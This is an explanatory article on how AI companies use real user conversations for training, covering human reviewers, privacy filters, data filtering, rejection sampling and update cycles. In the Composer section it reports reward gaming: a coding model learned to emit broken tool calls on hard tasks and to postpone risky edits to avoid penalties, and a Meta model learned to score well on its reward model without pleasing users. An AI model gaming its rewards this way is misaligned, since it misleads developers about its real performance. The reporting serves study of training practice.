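According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractor first summarises what the user was trying to achieve, then criticises several candidate answers and rates them from one to seven. Writing the summary first probably helps the contractor judge the answers by the user's purpose rather than by style alone. Four answers with four different marks yield six preference pairs, enough for the kind of training described earlier. The reports don't establish how OpenAI converts the marks into training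 data, and The Insider notes that the leaked material doesn't identify the model.

Much of the guidance is about how the model talks to users. Contractors mark down flattery, surplus emojis and stock "AI-speak". The model also mustn't pretend to be human. It may tell a user that it found some information but mustn't offer cooking advice "as a chef", an example given in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, so a well-written summary of the contract could get a high mark even if it gave the wrong notice period.

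The contractors don't see usernames, but they see the conversation, sometimes in full, with a summary of the user's memories above it. The summary sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they live. In some conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

OpenAI says it removes personal information first, but concedes that sensitive details can still get through. When 404 Media asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, OpenAI did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. According to that page, "a limited number" of authorised staff and outside service providers may see user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, and improve models. Only the last of these purposes depends on the training setting. Tom's Hardware found that the notice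 was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but in a place where few people would think to look.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. It said it reviews only chats from users who have its training setting on, and first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that access is limited to "a small number of personnel involved in model training". Neither statement gives a number to compare with the hundreds of people on Project Lily.

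Other companies also have people review conversations. Google warns users of its Gemini chatbot that people may review some saved chats. In August 2025, contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said that users shared private information, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Meta replied that it limits what personal information reviewers see and instructs them how to handle what they do see (Entrepreneur, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*).

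### How Privacy Filter masks personal details

OpenAI's tool for removing personal information is a small language model called Privacy Filter. The company has released a version that anyone can download and uses a further-trained version in its own work. Older tools match fixed formats, such as the @ in an email address. They work well on phone numbers but can't distinguish Jordan the country from a colleague named Jordan. Privacy Filter uses the surrounding words to make such distinctions.

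According to OpenAI, the model reads the whole text in one pass and uses the text before and after each token to label it. Each label marks the token as ordinary text or as part of an item in one of eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The labels also mark where each item begins and ends. A final step finds the most probable consistent sequence of labels, so that a surname, for instance, isn't cut in half. Software can then replace each item with a placeholder.

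If the user with the contract writes "I'm Anna Novak, I resigned on 3 May, is my notice period 30 or 60 days?", the reviewer might see a question from "[PRIVATE_PERSON]", who resigned on "[PRIVATE_DATE]". The part that matters for this answer is still visible. But if Anna had asked for the last day of her notice period, the filter would have hidden the resignation date the reviewer needed to check the answer.

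OpenAI measured the released version on PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark of texts with labelled personal details. Two figures describe the result. Recall is the share of real personal details that the filter finds, and precision is the share of its detections that really are personal details. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

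| Version of the benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.04% | 98.04% | 96% |
| After OpenAI corrected labelling errors | 96.79% | 98.08% | 97.43% |

For privacy, recall matters most, and the filter misses about 2% of the details it should find. A conversation can contain many such details. If each had an independent 2% chance of being missed, a conversation with ten of them would expose at least one about 18% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$). In real text the misses would probably cluster, so most conversations would expose nothing and a few would expose several details. Developers can adjust the filter to catch more, but it would then mask more harmless text too.

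The benchmark also gives little indication of how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of text. In another OpenAI test, on specialised material, the F1 score was only 54%, but a small amount of extra training raised it to 96%. OpenAI hasn't published a score for the version it applies to ChatGPT conversations, at least not alongside these results. It warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, that it makes more mistakes in short texts with little context, and that its accuracy may vary between languages and naming customs. For legal, medical and financial text, OpenAI recommends adding human review, which is a problem if the aim is to keep people from reading the details.

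### Why a conversation without names can still identify someone

OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. A conversation is anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out whose it is. De-linking removes the connection between a conversation and an account, and masking removes certain details from the text, but a company can do both without making the conversation anonymous.

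Suppose Anna's contract is for a job as a vet, and she mentions that she is leaving because of her son's rare illness. The filter has no category for professions, employers or medical conditions. If the memory summary places her in a region of a million people, and one resident in 10,000 is a vet, about 100 candidates remain. A family circumstance that applies to one in 100 of them would narrow this to a single person. Real details are rarely this independent, but each one tends to reduce the number further, and a reviewer who already knew Anna might recognise her from just one detail.

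Removing all such details would make the conversation much safer to share, but would also remove much of what a reviewer needs, since a useful answer to Anna depends on her job, her contract and her reasons for leaving. A contractor may also need the memory summary to understand why ChatGPT gave a particular answer, but the summary includes facts that the user never typed in that conversation.

### The dispute over human review

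The case for human readers is strongest where users reward the wrong thing, such as flattery. A contractor told to penalise flattery can mark down a flattering answer even if users liked it. Contractors can also compare answers in conversations that users didn't rate, which are nearly all of them. OpenAI could instead pay people to invent prompts, as developers often do, but these would miss many of the odd, half-explained requests that real users make. It is unknown how much Project Lily has improved ChatGPT. One contractor said that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted one another, so the ratings are unlikely to be fully consistent.

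Critics object mainly that users have not knowingly agreed to let people read their conversations. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations, and Cox thinks that most probably don't realise it. Neither opinion is survey evidence. The users who asked ChatGPT for confidentiality are better evidence, though such a request could also come from someone who knows about the reviewers and hopes to be left out. The setting's name, "Improve the model for everyone", sounds like permission for automatic training, but the same switch also lets people read the text. Someone might accept the training but not the reading, and ChatGPT offers no way to choose between them.

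The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argues that OpenAI therefore had this duty from the moment it collected each conversation. On that reading, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even if the contractors can't see usernames. The case did not involve OpenAI, however, and it is harder to say whether a sentence on a help page is enough to inform users.

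OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want others to review or use. This is reasonable for passwords, but Anna can't get useful advice about leaving her job without describing her situation. A temporary chat would suit her better. OpenAI doesn't use these chats to improve its models, so they should not reach the contractors on Project Lily, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

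## Filtering conversations before training

Permission to train on a conversation doesn't make it good training material. A record can be unwanted for very different reasons:

| Kind | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Anna gives her full name and home address | Look for personal details in the text |
| Unsafe | A user asks for help threatening an employer, and the model helps | Compare the request and the answer with a safety policy |
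| Low-quality | The answer repeats one sentence until it hits the length limit | Measure length and repetition, or check whether the answer fits the question |
| Duplicated | Thousands of users paste in the same prompt from social media | Compare the conversation with all the others |
| Unrepresentative | One popular chat character accounts for a fifth of the data | Count each group's share of the dataset |
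| Stylistically skewed | Preferred answers contain twice as many emoji as rejected ones | Compare the answers that training will reinforce with those it won't |

A reviewer can usually recognise a private, unsafe or low-quality conversation by reading it, but finding duplicates requires comparing conversations. A dataset may also be unrepresentative or skewed even when every conversation in it is acceptable. For example, an operator could read and approve every conversation and still train a model that talks like the most popular character, if that character dominates the data.

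Filters can be much simpler than those in this list. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put a set of chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of user message and reply. They removed one-character responses, profanities and invalid inputs, which cut the data by 1.9% to 45,179 pairs. They were concerned that people would use foul language with the bots and that the next model would learn from it. These checks remove some unsafe and low-quality records, but they would not detect duplicates or a topic that took up half the data. The profanity filter may also have removed useful evidence, because the researchers used the sentiment of users' messages as one of their rewards, and swearing at a bad answer is a clear sign of dissatisfaction.

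### Meta's pipeline

Meta's chat characters generate far more traffic than the company can train on. The pipeline Nie and colleagues describe reduces it in three phases.

Filtering begins with privacy and safety checks. Rules and trained models detect high-risk identifiers such as account numbers, and safety classifiers screen the text. These checks run before annotation as well as before training, so they also limit what annotators can read. The aim is to let no identifying information through, but Nie and colleagues publish no error rates for these checks.

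The next phase removes near-duplicates. A model called DRAMA-1B turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts as a position, with similar meanings close together. "What's my notice period?" and "How much warning do I have to give before I quit?" should be close together even though they have no words in common. The pipeline groups texts that are close together and drops some from each group until a chosen proportion of the data remains.

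Removing near-duplicates can discard useful conversations, because similar questions may have different answers. If two users paste in contracts that differ only in the notice period, the embeddings of their conversations will be almost identical. Dropping one then removes a contrast that could have helped the model learn to read the notice clause.

Removing near-duplicates also changes how common each topic is, since frequent requests lose the most copies. The last phase therefore adjusts the mix to match either the original traffic or the team's own targets. At least 10% of the conversations must be first turns, because the opening reply strongly affects the user's first impression. No character may account for more than 3%. The team also monitors language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, and the quality and difficulty of the prompts.

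A quota can be far more wasteful than a filter. Suppose 100,000 conversations remain and one character accounts for 20,000 of them. To bring its share down to 3%, the team can keep only $n$ of these, where

$$\frac{n}{80{,}000 + n} = 0.03, \qquad n \approx 2{,}474.$$

The cap removes the other 17,526 conversations, even though nothing is wrong with them. It is meant to make the data less typical of real use, so that the model learns to play many characters and not mainly the most popular ones.

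Nie and colleagues found that selecting difficult prompts for reinforcement learning by taking those whose answers got the lowest average reward picked role-play and romantic chats four times too often, because long conversations systematically received lower scores. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry formula only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

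The team now looks at how much the scores for a single prompt vary. Suppose the model's four answers to a romantic message score 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, and its four answers to the contract question score 7, 3, 6 and 2. The romantic message has the lower average (4.0 against 4.5), but its variance is only 0.005, compared with 4.25 for the contract question. The model answers the contract question well on some attempts and badly on others, so training has a good answer to reinforce. Adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt changes the average but not the variance, so variances are easier to compare between prompts. However, scores can also vary because the reward model is erratic on that kind of text.

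### Rejection sampling

Filtering leaves Meta with a set of real conversations, but the next model doesn't simply imitate the answers in them. Rejection sampling is a way of writing new answers and keeping only the best ones. For each prompt $x$, which includes the conversation so far, Meta's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the candidate model that is best suited to the prompt.
2. Have it write $k$ different answers, $y_1, \dots, y_k$.
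3. Score every answer with the reward model and find the highest score, $r_{\max} = \max_j r(x, y_j)$.
4. If $r_{\max}$ reaches a preset threshold $\tau$, add the prompt and the winning answer to the training set. Otherwise, drop the prompt.

The classifiers for a thumbs-up and for continued chat add their scores to the ranking. The next model then learns to imitate the top-ranked answers through supervised fine-tuning. A conversation that went badly can still be useful, because the user's message is kept even if the original reply is discarded.

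The candidates include models with 405 billion parameters, but Meta deploys only the 70-billion-parameter version because it is cheaper to run. The answers are therefore not strictly on-policy. To keep them reasonably close to on-policy, the team rebuilds the set from recent traffic for every new version.

Several attempts can make a mediocre model look much better. If a model gets the notice period right 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four answers is right is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. But the extra attempts improve the training set only if the reward model gives a correct answer the top score. If it scores a confident "60 days" above a correct "30 days", extra attempts make it more likely to select a confident mistake.

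The threshold also excludes prompts for which every answer was poor, and these may be where the model most needs to improve. Since scores aren't comparable between prompts, a single threshold probably excludes long conversations more often than short ones. Meta's later reinforcement learning stage partly makes up for this by concentrating on prompts with low or widely varying scores.

### What different filters miss

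Researchers have tested several kinds of privacy filter on the same texts, so the methods can be compared. The crudest is a word list, which rejects any conversation containing a listed word. It takes little computation, is predictable, and suits narrow problems, such as the creature words that OpenAI filtered out of its training data. But people often mention something without naming it. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) examined benchmark texts in eight languages that contained passport numbers, card numbers and three other kinds of official or financial number. Only 54% of the texts included a word that names the kind of number, such as "passport" or a translation of it. Among texts with card numbers, only 29% did. A filter that depended on these words would have missed the rest. Word lists also reject harmless text, such as a message from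 a user who quotes an insult to report it.

A rule looks for a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. It can find a card number even if the word "card" doesn't appear, but it also flags an order number in the same format. Rules are weakest where the information has no fixed format. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages. The most sensitive details included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

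| Detector | Type | Share of the most sensitive details found | F1 for all details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Rules, plus a tool that recognises names | 7% | 0.20 |
| GLiNER | Trained classifier | 42% | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained classifier | 57% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model with instructions | 74% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model with instructions | 77% | 0.64 |

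Presidio also found only 2% of shortened details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The comparison may overstate how well the general models perform, since a language model wrote the test texts. It also puts Privacy Filter at a slight disadvantage, because the benchmark has 51 categories and Privacy Filter has eight broad ones. Much of its 57% came from identity and account numbers, and it did poorly on subjects like religion that it wasn't designed to detect.

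Trained classifiers rely heavily on context. In its model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports a test on simple English examples that either gave a clue before the private detail ("This is my home landline number"), gave one after it, or gave none:

| Share of details found | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
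| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |

In a chat, the context that identifies a personal detail is often in an earlier turn. If the model asks for a phone number and the user replies with only digits, a filter that reads one message at a time has no context to identify them as a phone number. Reading the entire conversation should help, though OpenAI found that Privacy Filter missed more details as the distance between a detail and its explanation grew. The filter also found only 67% of numbers that users had spelled out in words. In another test, on languages that were rare or absent in its training data, it found from 80% of details in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

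Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that across 32 datasets the tool was best at detecting email addresses, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, addresses and finally names. In OpenAI's test, names were among the easiest details to detect. Real text is more varied than OpenAI's examples, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the apparent misses may also be correct decisions, because Uppala included general name-recognition datasets that label public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone.

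A model judge is a general language model that reads the conversation and applies written instructions. The French government uses one for compar:IA, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The judge checks each conversation for personal or sensitive information, as Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA*. If it finds any, the team leaves the entire conversation out of the published data, with its votes and reactions. This removes about 5% of conversations. The team considered masking individual details, as OpenAI does, but decided that masking could miss some details, distort the meaning or leave the person identifiable. That caution is sensible for data that anyone can download, because a mistake is very hard to undo after publication. People can use a public form to report conversations that the judge missed.

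Model judges handle unusual wording best, but they are expensive to run on millions of conversations, and their results depend heavily on the definition they apply. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel a benchmark using detailed written definitions. The original labels marked "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, while the new ones did not, because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin then scored the same output from their own detector against both sets of labels. It had found 92% of social security numbers according to the new labels but only 24% according to the old ones. When two stronger models judged a sample of the disputed cases, they agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time. A claim that a filter catches 95% of private conversations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as private.

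A filter that examines one conversation at a time will miss some problems, such as one person sending a thousand similar complaints, so operators may also need to assess users as well as individual conversations. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions.

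### How filtering errors add up

Suppose an operator has a million conversations, of which 1% are unwanted. A filter catches 95% of the unwanted ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the others:

| | Unwanted | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Kept | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter reduces the share of unwanted conversations from 1% to about 0.05%, but two thirds of the conversations it discards are acceptable. Acceptable conversations outnumber unwanted ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

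The filter removes 9,500 bad records but also 19,800 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad record does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. A conversation containing somebody's password easily meets that test, but a slightly dull one probably doesn't, so it makes sense to filter strictly for private details and leniently for dullness.

Hsu and Berlin compared several detectors after using 100,000 real conversations from WildChat to adjust them, so that each wrongly flagged a given kind of detail in at most 0.1% of the conversations. At that setting, their own detector found between 85% and nearly 100% of the details in one benchmark, depending on the category. A detector from NVIDIA found 98% of the email addresses but only 49% of the social security numbers. These figures use Hsu and Berlin's labels, on which they had trained their own detector, so the comparison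 favours it.

The 0.1% limit on false alarms applies separately to each of the detector's 12 categories. If the false alarms never overlapped, up to 1.2% of conversations would have at least one, or 12,000 in a million. An operator who discards every flagged conversation should therefore measure the combined error rate of all the filters.

Wrong rejections are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Questions about employment often contain names, dates and addresses, which can trigger a privacy filter. Suppose 30,000 of the acceptable conversations are about employment, and a quarter of the 19,800 wrong rejections fall on them. The topic then loses 16.5% of its acceptable conversations, although the overall rate is still 2%. A quota could restore the topic's share of the dataset, but only by giving more weight to conversations with fewer personal details. The training data might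 then include plenty of general questions about notice periods but too few from people like Anna, who describe their own situation.

### Composer's broken tool calls

In reinforcement learning, discarding one kind of record can also make the model produce more of it. This happened at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its model, Composer, on live users' reactions. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that other software carries out. If the format is wrong, the call fails.

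Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call never earned a negative reward, while a failed attempt could. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A simplified example shows how this can happen without anything like a plan to cheat. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, each record changes the weights in proportion to its reward, so discarding a record has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a hard task, where 20% of attempts succeed, trying earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than having the record discarded. On an easy task, where 90% succeed, trying earns 0.8 on average.

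If Composer initially emits a broken call 2% of the time, the formula from the first section (old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled) gives the new rate, with $\beta$ again at 0.5:

| Rate of broken calls after training | Cursor discards them | Cursor scores them −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Easy task | 0.4% | 0.06% |

When Cursor discards broken calls before training, they become three times as common on hard tasks and much rarer on easy ones. Training lowers the probability that the model attempts a hard task, and some of that probability must shift to broken calls, which are never penalised. An overall average could hide the problem because broken calls become rarer on tasks the model does well.

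Cursor's fix was to include broken tool calls as negative examples. In the simplified version, a broken call then gets the same penalty as a failed attempt, but an attempt might succeed. The penalty has to be large enough, because a broken call with a penalty of only 0.5 would still be a better choice than an attempt with an average penalty of 0.6.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking for clarification, which postponed risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, editing rates would have dropped sharply. Meta's thumbs-up classifier, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. Operators therefore can't assume that a model asks too many or too few questions without checking how their own reward treats them.

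Nie and colleagues at Meta also used bad answers that a simple filter would have removed. Their model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. They used answer length to find the prompts that triggered these loops, and penalized very long answers during reinforcement learning. Together with a change to how training handled the end of an answer, this reduced the rate of loops in live traffic by 57.8%. An operator should remove a bad answer if the model will be trained to imitate it, but the same answer may be worth keeping if the training can use negative examples.

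### Emoji in earlier turns

Stylistic skew is hard to filter because it appears across many records rather than in any single one. An emoji in a friendly reply is fine, but if the preferred answers consistently contain more emoji than the rejected ones, a reward model can learn to score replies by their emoji rather than their quality. Nie and colleagues track features such as length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases like "I feel like...". They compare how often each one appears in chosen and rejected answers, and in the answers that rejection sampling keeps and drops. They also filter the pairs that annotators rank, for example by limiting how much the two answers can differ in length or number of emoji. They repeat the measurements on the model after each stage of training to see which stage changed its style.

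Cleaning the reward model's input is not enough, however. In one experiment, the team removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emoji could not affect an answer's score. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues attribute the increase to the conversation history. Language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns, and the training prompts were real conversations whose earlier turns could contain emoji. The policy saw those emoji, although the reward model didn't. The experiment is good evidence that hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't stop the feature from spreading, but it doesn't fully establish why. The reward model could still have preferred cheerful wording, which tends to come with emoji. Another run with emoji also removed from the earlier turns would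 help separate the two explanations.

The team now cleans the prompts too. Its model had started writing "OMG" in about 4% of answers, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. A program removes or thins out such phrases and repairs broken formatting, both in the answers the model learns to imitate and in the conversation histories it sees during reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

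## How a correction reaches the model people are using

Filtering produces a better training set, but users notice nothing until the operator trains on it and releases the result. Training is also only one way to correct a live system. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, separates two things that experience can change: the model's weights, $\theta$, and a stored state, $s$, such as saved memories. One step of learning, $U_n$, combines both with new experience $e_n$:

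$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

In an agent with frozen weights, only $s$ changes. The operator's staff can also intervene directly by rewriting the model's instructions, blocking certain answers or restoring an earlier set of weights.

### Five routes

Suppose a chat model often takes the notice period from the wrong clause of a contract. The operator could instruct the model to quote the clause it relied on, or add a filter that holds back any summary whose notice period doesn't appear in the contract. The operator could also store a note for one user, or retrain the model for everyone. If the latest release introduced the fault, the operator could roll back to the previous checkpoint.

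| Route | What changes | How fast | For whom | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The text the model receives before each conversation | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Everyone using that product | Yes, by restoring the old text |
| Added filter | Separate software that blocks or replaces messages | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier | Everyone whose messages pass through it | Yes, by switching it off |
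| Stored memory | Notes that the system supplies to later conversations | Seconds to minutes | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Mostly, by deleting the note, though other notes may repeat it |
| New weights | The model itself | Hours at Cursor, weeks at Meta | Everyone who receives the release | Only by more training or a rollback |
| Rollback | Which checkpoint answers users | Minutes to about a day | Everyone on the withdrawn version | Yes, by releasing the newer checkpoint again |

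Instructions and filters are quick to apply because they don't change the weights, but this also means the model keeps its tendency to make the mistake. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in April 2025 before rolling the model back, and later used an instruction to stop GPT-5.5 from talking about goblins. If someone deletes such an instruction, or runs the same model in a product without it, the behaviour can return.

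In the system that Nie and colleagues describe at Meta, software automatically rejects unsafe prompts and replies during live chats. That works for safety, where no answer is often better than a wrong one. But a filter can't write a good answer, so if it blocks a bad summary of a contract, the user still needs a summary.

A rollback also removes the withdrawn release's other improvements. It leaves the feedback records in storage, so the next training run can bring the fault back unless the operator works out which records caused it.

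### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The fastest well-documented route to new weights comes from Cursor, the coding tool whose model learned to emit broken tool calls. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 has five steps:

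1. The editor records how programmers respond to the checkpoint now in use, which yields billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software turns those responses into rewards.
3. A training step works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and programmers' responses to it supply the data for the next cycle.

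All this takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish Composer's reward formula, but a simplified one exists for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which the company trained this way first. As Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, an accepted suggestion could earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

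$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to make the first suggestion and withhold the second, even though it isn't given the probabilities. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the main benefit to programmers was having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

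The tests in the fourth step include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Its requests are also much shorter than those in the public benchmarks, with a median of 390 characters, because real programmers leave out a lot of detail.

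Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. The test ran in Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't say how many five-hour cycles the improvement took. Cursor probably has enough users to measure changes this small, but readers can't check this from the reported figures.

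Two of the measures, how often users keep edits and how rarely they complain, are close to the reactions that Composer's training rewards. The results are therefore better evidence that training produced those reactions than that it improved the code. A model that attempted only safe edits would have more of them kept, and Composer did learn for a time to put off risky edits. The shorter wait benefits users, provided the model doesn't save time by checking less of its work.

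A five-hour cycle can use only feedback that arrives quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If nobody notices a bug in the edit until the following week, by then the model has already received its reward and Cursor has released many newer checkpoints.

Live feedback is also only part of Composer's training. The *Composer 2* report describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The argument for adding live data is that programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. Simulated sessions can teach the model to write code that passes tests, but real users' responses show whether it is the code they wanted.

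### Meta's release cycle

Meta's social chat characters change much more slowly. Nie and colleagues count 15 versions, beginning in January 2024, and give both April and September 2025 as the end of the work. The first seven versions stayed largely in-house. The other eight followed the public launch on 29 July 2024 and came out between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks.

After each release, the team trains new reward models and rebuilds its rejection-sampling set from recent conversations. It then trains the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The DPO stage is small, and the team uses it to patch urgent problems with safety and style. The team evaluates candidate checkpoints with automated tests, side-by-side human comparisons and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and then releases one to users.

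In one case, the characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected failures from live traffic and built training examples from them. It also found that the reward model gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts, so it gathered extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. Without this second correction, reinforcement learning could have pushed the model back towards English. The failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard set of test prompts.

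Update cycles like this predate both companies' systems. In 2022, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. Those comparisons came from crowdworkers talking to research models, so the updates did not yet draw on ordinary customers' reactions.

Meta runs an A/B test for every model update. It randomly assigns about 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to a control group with the old one, then compares them over a week. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. Engagement depth measures how much they use them, counting only people who used them at all. With $Y_{i,d}=1$ if user $i$ was active in period $d$ of the test, and $S_i$ for that user's total activity,

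$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}.$$

Depth can mislead if a new version drives people away. Suppose four users send 20 messages each and six send five each. Depth is 110/10, or 11 messages per user. If the six occasional users leave, depth rises to 80/4, or 20, even though the characters receive fewer messages in total. Breadth would fall, so it is worth reporting both.

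Seven of the eight released versions raised both measures, though some of the gains were too small to rule out chance. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, and version 11 raised depth by 18.2%. Users' corrections don't account for all of the gains, because version 9 also introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. The measures also cover only how much people chat, so a character could score well because people find it hard to stop talking to it.

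Version 12 was the exception, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. In tests before the release, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, compared with a usual win rate of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. The model had learned to score well with the reward model on familiar kinds of prompt, but this did not make it more appealing to real users. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two win rates, as a warning.

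### Why old feedback loses value

Both companies try to train on recent data because of staleness, the mismatch that develops when the model in training has moved on from the one that produced the data. Nie and colleagues measured one form of it by testing each reward model on preference data from before and after its own training. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for replies that annotators judged in logged conversations:

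| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model correctly predicts which of two replies an annotator preferred in more than 70% of comparisons from batches it has trained on, but in only 55% to 62% of those from later batches. For conversations that annotators held themselves, accuracy on later batches was even lower, between 50% and 55%, so a month-old reward model would have done little better than chance on new replies.

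The September model's score dropped immediately but didn't keep falling. It was 57.2% on October's data and 57.5% on December's, so "ageing" is a slightly misleading description. Each batch seems to differ from the others, perhaps because a new chat model writes different replies or because the team has changed what it asks annotators. Old data don't become harmful either, since the December model, which trained on all the batches, did as well on September's data as the September model had. It is therefore sensible to add new comparisons and keep the old ones.

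Prompts also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. A likely reason is that a prompt in a chat product includes the conversation so far, half of which the model wrote, so older prompts train the model to continue conversations it would no longer have.

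### Importance weights

Answers are the most sensitive to staleness. The standard method of reinforcement learning estimates how to improve a policy from answers sampled from that same policy. As Jain points out, the first update therefore makes every logged answer slightly out of date. The operator can collect new answers, as Cursor does, or correct for the difference with an importance weight:

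$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{served}}(y \mid x)}.$$

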